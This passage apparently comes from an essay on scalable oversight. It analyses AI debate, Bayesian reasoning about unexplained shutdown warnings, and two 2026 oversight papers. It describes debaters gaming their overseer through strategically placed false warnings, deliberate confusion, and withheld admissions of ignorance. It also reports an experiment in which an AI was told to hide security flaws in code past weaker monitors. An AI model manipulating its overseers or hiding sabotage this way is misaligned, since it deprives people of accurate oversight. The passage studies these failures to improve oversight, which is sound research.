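The model does allow for another reason to be careful. Suppose the trader would rather bet on a horse, which she understands, than bet that her oil contracts will earn more than a certain amount, though either bet could win her $100. Ordinary decision theory then implies that she thinks the horse is more likely to win than the contracts are to earn that much, so she should prefer betting against the contracts to betting against the horse. Walker and Dietz think she may reasonably prefer the bet about the horse in both cases, because she generally prefers actions she understands. They call this ignorance aversion, meaning a preference for the better understood of two actions with the same expected payoff.

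Shutting down the plant is always worth 0, so the overseer understands that option completely. Ignorance aversion therefore always counts against continuing, and an overseer with enough of it would never run the plant. The comparison would be less one-sided if shutting down also had unknown dangers.

### What an unexplained warning is worth

Suppose r starts at 2%, so continuing is worth about 2.4. The debater for shutdown warns of an unlisted danger that it cannot explain in terms the overseer understands. In the past, it has given this kind of warning in 90% of the cases where an unlisted failure was really coming. It has also given one in 30% of the cases where no such failure was coming. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises r to

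(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 5.8%

This is above 4.3%, so the overseer should shut down. If the debater warns in half of the harmless cases, r rises only to about 3.5%, and the overseer should continue.

| How often the debater warns when no unlisted failure is coming | r after a warning | Value of continuing after a warning | Average value per shift if the overseer always obeys |
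|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8% | −1.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 3.5% | +0.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% (it warns on every shift) | 2.0% | +2.4 | 0 |

An overseer who ignored every warning would average 2.4 per shift. Obeying the warnings is better than that with the 30% debater and worse with the other two. The warning may be worded identically in all three cases, so the overseer can judge an unexplained warning only by the debater's record.

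An overseer who always obeys warnings of inexplicable danger gives the debater arguing for shutdown a veto over running the plant. This debater wins whenever the plant closes, so it will soon learn to warn on every shift. It doesn't need to name several dangers, as a debater might to wear down a sceptical judge. If the opponent replies that shutting down has an inexplicable danger too, the overseer cannot obey both warnings.

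Even an overseer who calculates carefully can lose most of the benefit of the warnings. With these figures, warnings are worth obeying as long as the debater gives them in fewer than about 41% of harmless cases. A debater who knows this can give false warnings in just under that share of harmless cases. The overseer should still obey each warning, but will average about 2.4 per shift, no more than by ignoring them all, because the needless shutdowns cancel out the gain from the failures prevented.

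A penalty for false warnings would help, but somebody has to find out which warnings were false. If the overseer obeys a warning, the plant doesn't run, so nobody sees whether it would have failed. The evidence has to come from inspections after a shutdown, or from past shifts whose outcome the debater has not seen. Real failures are also rare. If 2% of shifts end in failure, a test on 1,000 past shifts would include about 20 failures. If the debater gave a warning before 18 of the 20, the true share of failures it detects could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A good record on old kinds of failure may also be weak evidence that the debater would detect a new kind.

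### Rewarding a debater who admits ignorance

The overseer could also refuse to pick a winner. A debater could then earn the reward that Irving and colleagues proposed for justified admissions of ignorance. In the holiday debate, for instance, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues explain that Bob could defeat her only by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets for the traveller.

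They illustrate the idea with a game in which two players take turns choosing a branch of a tree. One wants to finish at a high number and the other at a low number. The debate is about whether the low player can keep the result to 4 or less, and it allows each player only one move.

In one version of the tree, the low player can always reply by moving to a 4 or a 2. Two moves are enough to prove the claim, so nobody can justify an admission of ignorance. In another version, the high player moves to a point where the low player can either end the game at 10, which is too high, or move to a position where the high player would need a third move. The low player takes the second option to avoid the 10, and the debate runs out of moves. The high player has then shown that the debate was too short to settle the question.

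The overseer's failed test on R does not prove that R exists. If they sort records with and without R no better than chance, even after a good lesson, they clearly cannot judge a dispute about it. But they would do equally badly if a debater had invented R and labeled the records at random.

Irving and colleagues write that "honest ignorance is fine", whereas successful lies could be disastrous. Ignorance is fine when the decision can wait, but the plant must either run or stop while the overseer remains ignorant. If it stops whenever the overseer justifiably admits ignorance, the debater arguing for shutdown can get one by keeping the overseer confused. If it keeps running, the debater arguing for continued operation has the same incentive.

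Irving and colleagues also concede that debaters could admit ignorance too often or too rarely. Debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters constantly admitted ignorance, but they might not notice if a debater wrongly failed to admit it and the opponent could not win by pointing this out. The second failure is more likely with an unaware overseer, because a debater can claim that the list of dangers is complete and the overseer will see nothing wrong with the claim.

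### When should the AI system ask, and when should it hold back?

Two models from 2026 approach the choice without a debate. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game between an AI system and a person. Only the person knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI system knows whether its proposed action is safe. The AI system can act at once, or accept a penalty to ask her first.

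In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the human operator can't see this. The grab is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she values the grab at 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. If she treats a question from the robot as uninformative, asking is pointless, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it knows of a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the question alone and stop the grab.

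The operator doesn't need to know what a shelf bracket is, so in this respect the model suits an overseer who doesn't understand R. It leads to the same conclusion about records. A robot that asked in both safe and dangerous cases would leave her at 30%. Tong suggests designing the system so that its questions are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. But the robot shares the operator's goal, so it has no reason to waste a question. A debater rewarded for every shutdown would use a limited supply of warnings on whichever shifts it liked.

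Tong's model does not allow for a contingency missing from the person's list. The operator already assigns a probability to the robot knowing about a hazard, and a value to every possible outcome. She is like an overseer who has already settled on a figure for r. She can also learn by letting the robot act and watching what happens, but in the plant that could mean a loss of 100.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, need no list of contingencies. Several overseers, who may be weaker AI models, score each action that a stronger system proposes. The more their scores differ from those they give a safe default action, the larger the penalty on the proposal. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and after each round it changes by

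η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285. Each harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. For about half, they told the AI system to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten weaker overseers reviewed the code. Without any oversight, 55.0% of the chosen solutions contained a hidden flaw and 29.0% solved the task. With a target of 5%, 5.0% contained a flaw and 14.3% solved the task. Always choosing the safe default solved 12.0%, so most of the protection meant giving up useful work.

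This method allows for contingencies the overseers have never thought of, because λ rises after any recorded loss, whatever caused it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays within the target even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action, which is shutting down in the plant example, causes no loss, and that somebody can recognise a loss when it happens.

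The overseers may nonetheless give a shift with R the same score as a shift without it. The method then cannot tell the two apart, so more caution will close the plant on both. It also gets information about R only after a failure. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, where waiting for the first loss could be fatal.
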